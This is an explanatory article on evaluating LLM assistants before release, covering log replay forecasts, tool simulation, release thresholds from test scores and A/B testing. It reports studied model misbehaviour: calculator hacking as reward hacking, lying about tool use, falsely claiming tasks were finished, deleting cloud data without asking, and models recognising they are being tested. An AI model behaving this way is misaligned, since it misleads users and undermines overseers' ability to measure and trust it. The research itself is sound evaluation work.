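Whether to wait for a failure to appear in the logs before testing for it depends largely on how rare and how serious it is. Suppose the travel assistant reveals another customer's passport number in one conversation out of 10,000, or about once a week. A team reading 100 random traces every two weeks would need roughly 30,000 traces for a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take more than eleven years. The company already knows that this must never happen, so it gains nothing by waiting for an example.

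But testing every requirement can take a lot of human labeling. If a specification contains 80 requirements and each needs its own LLM judge, then at 100 to 200 labels per judge, the judges need 8,000 to 16,000 human labels before anyone has shown that most of the failures they check for actually occur. Checks that can be written in code need far fewer. For example, a program can search a reply for passport numbers that don't belong to the customer, and a few examples are enough to confirm that it works.

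The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. *AI Evals* makes an exception for clear constraints, such as a rule never to mention competitors, and recommends that the regular test set cover important workflows as well as past failures. A set made only of past failures would not show whether a change had broken something that used to work. T-Tech combines tests from its traffic with public tests of general ability because its internal applications come and go too quickly for each to build up a useful log.

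For the travel company, I would write tests from the specification for any rule whose violation would be serious, and for anything else that code can easily check. I would use LLM judges only for failures that people have seen in the log. I would also use the specification to write cases for services that the company promises but customers rarely request. Customers had stopped asking for pet bookings because the assistant failed at them, so a common need looked rare in the log.

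Neither source is complete. The coding agent whose database stopped storing data broke an unwritten requirement, which no test based on the specification would have covered. Toloka's account of Shopify suggests a way to connect the two. When reviewers find a new kind of case, they update the labelling guidelines, and the ground truth set becomes a specification of what the product should do. If the travel company decides that a stranded guest should get a room before a refund form, it can write that rule down, use the logged request as the rule's first test, and then write several more for guests whose flights, trains or hire cars have been cancelled.

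## Replaying real conversations through a new model before release

Every logged request that becomes a test needs editing and a grader, and the requests selected tend to be cleaner than live traffic. A team can skip much of this work by replaying customers' conversations with the old version of a product through the new version and grading the new replies. Nobody has to list intents beforehand, because a random sample of conversations already includes intents the test set doesn't cover.

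*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most detailed trial of this idea. It uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, a method called Deployment Simulation.

### The five steps

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the prefix.
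2. Give each prefix to the candidate model, under conditions as close to production as possible, and let it write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each, and count. If 20 of 100,000 replayed replies contain harassment, the forecast for live traffic is 20 per 100,000.
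5. After release, run the same search and the same graders on live traffic, and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a stranded guest wrote to the travel company, the assistant asked for a booking number, the guest gave it, and the assistant sent a refund form. The guest replied angrily. The replay keeps the first three messages and has the new version write an answer in place of the form. It also drops the guest's angry reply, because the guest was responding to the old version.

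A replay has to include the earlier turns of each conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received only the last user message of a conversation. Removing the earlier turns materially changed 44.7% of the answers and lowered judged satisfaction by nearly half a point on a scale from 0 to 4.

The new model writes only one reply to each prefix. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But the old model wrote all the earlier replies in the prefix, so the method could miss a problem that builds up over a conversation, such as increasing flattery.

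### How OpenAI tested it

The trial used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as telling a user that a task was finished when it wasn't.

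Most of these behaviours occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies, which is why OpenAI needed so many conversations. The travel company's failures are far more common. If its assistant fails on a quarter of requests, replaying 1,000 conversations would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 2.7 percentage points.

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed and the live replies. A consistent grading mistake would affect both sets, so the forecast could match the live figure even if both figures were wrong. The trial tests how well replay predicts the grader's count on live replies.

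OpenAI's researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after release. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are better evidence, though the main ones also came after release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved its replay system after the launch, and registered a new set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

### Why a collection of past failures misleads

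The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a set of real production prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, which OpenAI already used for launch decisions. The set covers nine kinds of harmful content, so three successive releases gave 27 comparisons. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

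Both methods start from real traffic, but a set of past failures is a biased sample of it. Suppose an old version of the travel assistant fails 2,500 of 10,000 requests. A new version fixes 1,000 of those but fails 1,000 others that the old version handled, so both versions succeed on 75% of live requests. On a test set drawn only from the old failures, the old version would score 0% and the new one 40%, because the set includes every request the new version fixed and none that it broke.

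Failure rates on such a set can move in the opposite direction from the live rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Replay had forecast a fall from 26.1 to 14.3. None of the models failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not show whether the live rate would rise or fall, although it changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18 with each release. Extremism accounts for three of the set's six misses.

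OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these hard prompts do not represent average production traffic. To convert them into live rates, the researchers had to fit a separate formula for each category, using only three earlier releases. For non-violent wrongdoing, the formula gave 0.7 per 100,000, while replay gave 12.0 and the live rate was 11.4. Hard prompts are still useful for testing for severe failures that a random sample would rarely contain.

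Replay did better only on large changes. In the other 14 comparisons, it predicted the direction correctly eight times, and Challenging Prompts did so nine times. Small changes are harder to predict and usually matter less, but the evidence for replay's advantage on large changes comes from only 13 comparisons, all of one company's models.

### Forecasts of the actual rates

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and live rates by the smaller. The median error across the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was a factor of 1.5. If the live rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 per 100,000 are both wrong by that factor.

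Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is weak evidence of accurate forecasting. Some behaviours are always a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the live rates. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of just under 0.9 for replay, and about the same for a forecast that simply reuses the GPT-5.2 rates.

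Replay also did little better than that assumption on other measures. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its overall score was no better. The table shows some of replay's best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
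| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

The overall score depends on how the researchers weighed such errors. For a forecast rate p and a live rate q, the penalty is −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)], which is smallest when p equals q. This rule penalises errors on common behaviours more heavily, so the forecast for fabricated facts, which was wrong by a factor of 2.5, incurred a larger extra penalty than the one for calculator hacking, which was wrong by a factor of 21. Without fabricated facts, replay would have come out ahead overall. An earlier version of the analysis had replay slightly ahead because someone had copied GPT-5.2's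 rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a mistake the researchers later corrected.

OpenAI stresses the 11 behaviours whose live rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the live rate better than a forecast of no change for eight of those, but for only three of the other nine. Focusing on the 11 overstates replay's advantage, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours picked for having changed. A team also can't know before release which behaviours will change that much.

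Replay estimated rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts, with a smaller error in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But that analysis includes corrections the team made after seeing the results. Replay's forecasts from before the release were closer than those from Challenging Prompts in seven of nine categories, though chance could explain that lead (p = 0.13).

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. A user may then believe that an answer came from a source when the model never looked for one. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, a form of Goodhart's law in which a model earns reward during training in a way its developers did not intend.

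Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. OpenAI had no test for it because nobody had thought of it, and GPT-5's logs couldn't have revealed it because GPT-5 didn't do it. The researchers found it by replaying ordinary GPT-5 conversations through GPT-5.1 and searching the new replies.

They ran this search after GPT-5.1 was already public, so it shows only that OpenAI could have caught the problem in time. The result is also a single success with a common behaviour. No other serious new misbehaviour turned up in these releases, so nobody knows how well the search finds less common ones.

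A search of 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's live traffic found no new behaviours, and the researchers calculated how common a behaviour could be and still be missed. They assumed that the search would notice any behaviour with at least ten examples. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would be expected 20 times in that sample, and would appear fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. If the search is as sensitive as they assumed, new behaviours more common than about 3 per 100,000 replies are therefore unlikely.

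Finding calculator hacking was easier than forecasting its rate. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2. The behaviour seemed to be disappearing when it had tripled. OpenAI later reported no calculator hacking in replayed conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is encouraging, but it needs checking against live traffic because the GPT-5.4 forecast was far too low.

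### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from production, or because people hold different conversations with the new model than they did with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 after its release. The conversations and the model were then the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay conditions or from chance. The forecast error splits into two ratios:

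forecast / live = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / live).

The first ratio measures the error from changes in the conversations, and the second measures the error from unfaithful replay. The largest errors came mostly from the replay conditions. With perfect conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Changes in the conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the calculator-hacking error, and the replay explains the remaining factor of at least eight.

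The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. They also suspect that they drew prefixes from too long a period. Behaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, so the most recent conversations may give better forecasts. OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those weeks, which makes the comparison less certain.

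The travel company can run the same check before it has a new version to test. If its current assistant fails 25% of the time in production but only 15% of the time when the company replays the same conversations, the replay is too easy, perhaps because the copied booking system never times out.

OpenAI now reports this check with its forecasts. For GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also replays the same conversations through the old and new models and compares the results, so that faults in the replay largely cancel. It used this method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often, up from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%.

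The last of the five steps has proved harder to keep up. After publishing forecasts for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed its replay system so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the live results. A team that wants to know how far to trust its forecasts should keep the old setup running until it has scored them.

Replaying both versions also avoids a common mistake in reading logs. If business travellers choose a new assistant more often and are also harder to please, its ratings will make it look worse than it is. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment combined with replay is enough for a fair comparison, and that the log only makes the estimate more precise. The experiment is necessary because customers never see the replayed replies, so they can't rate them or ask follow-up questions.

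### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Replayed conversations look like real use because everything before the last reply is real. The researchers measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, checked the model's written reasoning for remarks about an alignment test, and checked the same reasoning for any mention of grading or oversight.

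| | Live traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Conventional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations raised slightly less suspicion of being tested than live traffic did. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant attributes this difference to tool errors and other surprises, which make models suspect a test and are rarer in a replay without simulated tools.

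Newer models are more likely to suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra also had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol (34 against 73). The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, so the suspicion that Astra wrote down does not explain its better result, though suspicion that it didn't write down might.

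Replacing only the last reply also leaves traces of the model that wrote the earlier ones. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) regenerated up to nine of the last messages in a conversation, then had models rate how likely the conversation was to be a test. Conversations that began with Claude still got different ratings from those that began with GPT or Gemini models, however many messages the researchers replaced. The original model accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in ratings. OpenAI's trial used only one family of models, so it did not test this problem. If the travel company were switching suppliers, it could look separately at prefixes that contain only a customer's first message, because the old model wrote nothing in those.

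### Simulating tools

Replay is harder when the assistant can take actions. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and those files will have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems is also unsafe, because it could delete data or leak secrets, which are behaviours the test is meant to catch before release.

OpenAI has a second language model play the part of the tools. The candidate model asks for a file or runs a command, and the simulator writes what the tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, and gave the simulator four aids:

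- The original conversation, so that an identical call gets an identical result. This also reproduces the original failures, such as a lost connection, which often trigger misbehaviour.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely.
- A searchable collection of earlier tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

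To test realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, where guessing would give 50%. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator's prompt against this judge over eight rounds, strengthening the judge as they went. In later replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42%, so the simulation is good but still detectable.

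Some evidence suggests that the forecasts are accurate. Replaying GPT-5.4's coding tasks through GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates close to those in live use. Replay also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase similar in size to the predicted one when it monitored staff use of the model.

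The travel company could build a smaller simulator from its booking system's logged responses and a copy of the bookings. The log helps less when the new assistant does something the old one didn't. If the old assistant sent a stranded guest a refund form and the new one searches for hotels, the log contains no search results to copy, so the simulator has to invent them.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

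Outside researchers rarely have production logs. The public conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used come from WildChat, a collection of about a million chats. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to let them publish the conversations.

For three GPT-5-series models, forecasts of behaviour rates based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fairly old and ordinary questions can be enough to reveal a new model's unwanted behaviour. Replaying the WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in production, although people had written the messages more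 than a year before the model existed.

Some errors are much larger than the average, especially for agentic behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of their WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Without it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most.

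WildChat allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its prompts through 15 models from four developers and used an OpenAI model to check the responses for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal dangerous tendencies or because both methods mostly measure everyday faults such as invented facts.

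Public chats are a poor substitute for a specialised product's own conversations. The travel company might learn from WildChat that a new model flatters people, but not whether it can change the date of a trip that involves two airlines. Even a few hundred conversations from a small trial of the product would be more useful.

### What a replay leaves out

Rare failures may never appear in a replay. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a replay of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and then correcting the rates for the uneven sample. Until that works, companies still need tests that people write for specific dangers.

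The OpenAI trial also excluded business accounts, programmers using the models through the API, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The ChatGPT forecasts don't apply to these groups, which may use the models quite differently. The separate coding study covered only OpenAI's own staff. Any team that replays its log should list what it dropped and treat that traffic as untested.

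No method of sampling old conversations can provide a representative set of requests that involve a new model's new abilities. If the travel company's next assistant can book pets onto flights, customers will start asking about carriers, vaccinations and connecting airports. The old log contains few such conversations because customers had learned not to ask. The company could write some test cases by hand, but it will get representative ones only after some customers have used the new version.

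## Deciding when a test score is enough to release a change

A replay can't show how customers would react to a new version. An A/B test can, but it is slow, so for each new prompt or model a team has to decide whether to release it based on its test score, drop it, or run an A/B test.

Schultzberg (2026) works out when a team at a company like Spotify could safely skip the A/B test. The main condition is that, for past changes comparable to the new one, gains on the test set predicted gains for users. If that holds, skipping the A/B test saves a lot of time, because Schultzberg notes that test sets take only hours to run.

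### What past changes have to show

Teams usually validate a test set by checking that its LLM judge agrees with people about individual replies, or that its ranking of models matches users' preferences. Neither check shows that a higher score means a better product.

Suppose the travel company's judge gives every reply the same grade its staff would. A new prompt makes refund answers more complete, and the test score rises three points. If customers could already get their refunds from the shorter answers, the live success rate won't change, even though the judge's grades were correct.

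Ranking models correctly is weak evidence that a test can judge a small change, because the models often differ greatly in quality. Almost any sensible test will rank a leading model above a poor one, but the same test may be useless for choosing between two prompts whose live success rates differ by half a percentage point.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with biomarkers. Patients with a better blood reading may live longer, yet a drug that improves the reading may not prolong anyone's life. Statisticians therefore check across trials whether drugs with larger effects on the biomarker also had larger effects on survival. Schultzberg applies this idea, called trial-level surrogacy, to software. Each past change counts as one trial with two results, its gain on the test set and its gain for users in an A/B test. The squared correlation between these gains, R², is the share of the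 variation in A/B test gains that the test-set gains explain.

### How noise hides the relationship

Both numbers are estimates because a test set has limited cases and an A/B test has limited users. In Schultzberg's example, a company has records of 200 past changes to a support agent. A judge grades whether each reply resolves the customer's ticket correctly. The live outcome is a resolved problem with no hand-off to a human and no repeat contact within seven days. All gains are in percentage points.

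| | Test score | Live outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average true gain | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of true gains | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance added by noise | 1 | 0.09 |
| Variance the company observes | 5 | 0.18 |

The true R² is 0.6, so the covariance between the two gains is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) = 0.4648. Unrelated errors leave the covariance unchanged but increase both variances. The company would therefore calculate

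R² = 0.4648² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.216 / 0.90 = 0.24,

and might abandon a useful test set. To correct this, it subtracts the noise from each variance, which gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

The correction fails if the errors are correlated, as they can be when a judge scores the same live sessions that supply the outcome. With a correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate averages 0.86, which makes the test set look far better than it is. The corrected estimate can also be wrong if the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an offline check. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the corrected R² is then 1 when the true value is 0.6.

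### The release rule

Write μ_S and μ_Y for the average gains on the test set and in live use, C for the covariance, and A for the variance of test gains including noise. If the gains follow a normal distribution, a change with a test gain of x has an expected live gain of

m(x) = μ_Y + (C/A)(x − μ_S).

For a two-point test gain, the expected live gain is 0.05 + (0.4648/5) × 1.5 = 0.19 points. The actual live gain varies around that figure with variance v = 0.09 − C²/A = 0.0468, a standard deviation of 0.2163. The expected gain is therefore 0.88 standard deviations above zero, so there is about a 19% chance that the change does nothing for users or harms them.

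To keep this risk below a chosen level, the test gain has to reach

x* = μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y) × A/C,

where z is 1.645 for a 5% risk. For the support agent, this is 0.5 + (1.645 × 0.2163 − 0.05) × 5/0.4648 = 3.79 points. The same reasoning lets the company drop a change whose score falls by more than about 3.9 points, with at most a 5% risk of losing something helpful. Anything in between goes to an A/B test.

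The 5% risk applies to a change that scores exactly at the threshold. Changes with larger gains are less risky, so on average only 2.5% of released changes fail to help. If a team keeps revising each change until it just clears the threshold, its average risk rises toward 5%, because its releases then cluster near the threshold.

| True R² | Test gain needed for 5% risk | Released on score | Dropped on score | Sent to an A/B test |
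|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.28 points | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.79 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.35 points | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

Even with a strong relationship, most changes still need an A/B test. Accepting a 10% risk lowers the threshold to 2.94 points and lets the company release 13.7% of changes on their scores alone. Dropping a good idea often does less harm than releasing a bad one, so a company might accept a higher risk when dropping changes. At 20%, it could drop any change whose score falls by two points or more, which is about 13% of all changes.

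A small test set raises the threshold. Suppose a new prompt changes the result on 16 of the travel company's 200 cases. The standard error of the gain is then roughly (√16)/200, or two points, compared with one point in Schultzberg's example. With everything else the same, the gain needed for a 5% risk becomes 6.7 points, so the prompt would have to fix 15 of the 16 cases and break only one.

### Which changes are comparable

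Mixing different kinds of change can create a correlation between test scores and live results that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose model upgrades usually bring large gains on both the test set and live traffic, while prompt edits bring small gains on both. Across all changes, higher scores go with better live results, even if the score doesn't help predict which upgrade or which prompt edit is better. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is zero within each of two groups and 0.81 when they are combined.

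A simulation shows the effect of this mistake. R² was 0.72 for changes modelled on prompt edits and 0.02 for changes modelled on model swaps. A rule fitted to both groups together, with a nominal risk of 5%, released 9.8% of the model swaps, and 10.6% of those releases failed to help.

Separating changes by type won't reveal every such mixture. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group whose test gains were only weakly related to live gains. Schultzberg's method gave roughly the right overall R², but 26% of released changes failed to help, although the method was supposed to limit that share to 10%. At the travel company, the hidden group could be prompt rules that improve answers to tested requests but worsen answers to untested ones. Such a rule looks like any other prompt edit, and its test gain may be large.

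The rule also needs more data than most teams have. Estimation error pushed the failure rate above the rule's 5% limit in a fifth of simulated companies with 100 past changes and in 6% of those with 400.

### A judge that is less accurate on one version

The noise in the release rule averages out as the test set grows, but a judge's bias doesn't. In Schultzberg's example, the old version gives good replies 63% of the time and the new one 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies and wrongly passes 5% of its bad ones, so the old version scores

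0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55%.

If the judge were equally accurate on the new version, that version would score 60.25%. The judge would shrink the two-point improvement to 1.7 points but get its direction right. Now suppose the new version writes in a style that the judge sometimes mistakes for a poor answer, so that the judge passes only 87% of its good replies. Its score becomes

0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30%.

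A real gain of two points now looks like a loss of a quarter of a point. Running more cases would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. The bias can also favour the new version, since language models sometimes give higher scores to text they generated.

To check whether the judge is less accurate on one version, people label replies from both versions without knowing which is which, and the team uses those labels to compare the judge's error rates. Validating the judge only on the old version's replies could miss this problem. This check matters most when the company changes models, because a new model is likely to change the style of every reply.

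### Whether test scores have predicted A/B results

Schultzberg tried the rule on public data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. Excluding faulty and small experiments left 183. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

The corrected R² was 0.023. At a 10% risk, a headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip the A/B test, so every change went to one. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise can't explain the low R². But Schultzberg had deliberately chosen a judge that rated clarity when the outcome was clicks, and a headline can win clicks by withholding information. The result shows that the rule sends changes to an A/B test when the test set measures the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that a better-matched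 test would fail.

Evidence from AI products is mixed. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether users of an assistant at Meta would return within six hours, and used it to score each candidate version on 4,832 fixed examples. In an early batch of A/B tests, the raw score predicted the wrong direction in all 22 comparisons between models from different capability tiers.

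A formula fitted to earlier experiments corrected this, mainly by including whether the new model came from a higher or lower tier. Li and colleagues then applied the formula, unchanged, to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It made 75 confident predictions. The A/B tests confirmed 58 of them, contradicted none and were inconclusive on the other 17. By contrast, the tests contradicted 31 of the 72 predictions based on the raw score.

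The formula was less impressive when both versions came from the same tier, as they usually do when a team edits a prompt. In these comparisons, A/B tests confirmed 25 of the formula's 42 confident predictions and 23 of the raw score's 40. Meta uses the formula to choose which candidates to A/B test, but still requires an A/B test before a launch.

GitHub Copilot's developers compared scores on several offline tests with results from 20 completed A/B experiments and found no statistically significant correlation after adjusting for the number of comparisons (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*). Models that scored higher on simulated editing sessions tended to have more suggestions accepted, but also more dismissed, so that test may partly reward making more suggestions. Each phase of the project had at most ten experiments,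 and both measurements were noisy, so the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

At the bank Nubank, by contrast, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports a strong correlation between simulated and live results. A new agent raised the share of customers who solved their problem without staff by 29 percentage points, and a difference that large is easier to predict than the fraction of a point a prompt edit might bring. A team can't assume that any of these correlations will hold for its own tests, so it has to measure the correlation itself.

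Until then, a test set is better for rejecting changes than for approving them. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024) recommends treating offline results mainly as necessary conditions. If the new assistant shows one customer another's passport number in testing, the company should drop that version, whatever average success rate the formula predicts.

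### Audit experiments

A team that uses the release rule stops collecting some of the evidence that justified it. In Schultzberg's example at 10% risk, the company runs A/B tests only on changes that move the test score by −3.0 to +2.9 points. If changes with larger gains stopped helping users, the company would have no A/B results to show it.

Goodhart's law makes that failure likely, since people who know that a large enough gain will get a change released will look for ways to produce that gain. Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes a similar risk with live metrics. Listeners who like more songs may stay with the service longer, but pushing them to like songs could fill their libraries with music they don't want and drive them away.

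The remedy is to A/B test a random fraction of the changes that would otherwise have skipped the test. The selection should be random because auditing only the changes the team doubts would bias the results. The company can release an audited change at once and keep a small group of users on the old version for comparison, so an audit need not delay the release. In the example, audited changes should average a live gain of 0.38 points. If the average falls well below that, the company goes back to A/B testing every change.

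Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, test gains above two points increasingly came with harm to users. Without audits, the company kept releasing about 19 changes per period based on their scores, and about six of them did not help. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs. When the company audited 40% of the changes it released based on their scores, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three and a half periods.

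That speed depends on how many changes a company considers. With ten a month, it would release only one or two on their scores alone and, at the same audit rate, would finish about one audit every two months. It would learn more by testing every change that qualifies for release on its score, and would lose little.

### Limits of A/B tests

Many products have too little traffic for a precise A/B test. Schultzberg's example assumes that each test measures live success with a standard error of 0.3 points. For the travel company, whose success rate is 75.1%, each version would need 2 × 0.751 × 0.249 / 0.003² ≈ 41,600 conversations. Testing two versions would take all the company's traffic for more than eight weeks, and 200 such experiments in sequence would take about 32 years. The problem is worse for a company like T-Tech, which would have to divide its traffic among more than 200 applications.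 Li and colleagues say that even at Meta, each test takes seven days to give a result and teams compete for a limited number of slots.

An overall average can also hide serious harm to a small group. If a new prompt lowers success for stranded hotel guests from 45% to 20%, overall success falls by only an eighth of a percentage point. But after four weeks of evenly split traffic, each version would have handled about 100 of these guests, enough to make a 25-point difference clear. The company should therefore break down A/B results by intent, including intents its test set doesn't cover. If it checks 100 intents, about five will look significantly different by chance, so someone has to read the conversations before acting on a difference.

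The same problem arises when a team checks many metrics. Gong and colleagues tracked 12 metrics in each experiment. Their final configuration reduced dismissed suggestions by 10%, with a p-value of 0.045, but the result was no longer significant after they corrected for testing multiple metrics. They also warn that choosing the version with the best A/B results can exaggerate its benefit, an example of regressional Goodhart in live data.

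Some outcomes take too long to measure before a release. For example, a seven-day test can't show whether customers will book again next summer. Other outcomes are too harmful to wait for. A team working on medical software should not count injuries to find out whether a summary was wrong.

A problem may also leave the metric unchanged or even raise it, as when GPT-4o's sycophantic update did well in its A/B tests. Meta's classifier predicts whether people come back within six hours, but Li and colleagues point out that someone may return because the answer was useful or because it wasn't.

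Tracking several outcomes helps teams decide whether to release a change. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a secondary measure, such as crashes or retention, got worse. No offline evaluation had flagged those problems. Offline tests can also catch faults that live metrics miss. Gong and colleagues kept 19 hand-picked cases to screen for faults such as duplicated code, which aggregate A/B metrics did not reveal.

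### Shadow runs and staged rollouts

In a shadow run, the old and new versions both receive live requests, but customers see only the old version's replies. The team stores and grades the new version's replies. Unlike a replay of last month's log, a shadow run uses current requests and booking records. As with a replay, customers can't react to the new replies, and the team has to block or simulate the new version's actions, or both versions might change the same booking.

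Shadow runs suit products where a mistake could do serious damage. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk clinical uses, where staff can check the recorded outputs before anyone relies on them. For agents that change records, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests either a shadow run or a stage in which a person approves each action.

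The next step is a staged rollout, or canary release, in which a small share of customers get the new version and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. Spotify uses rollouts to release an idea safely and A/B tests to find out whether it is good. A small first stage can detect only large failures. If the travel company gives the new assistant 5% of its traffic, the assistant will handle 500 conversations in a week, and its success rate will have a margin of error of nearly four points, so the company would notice a collapse but not a two-point decline. Only two or three of those conversations would come from stranded guests.

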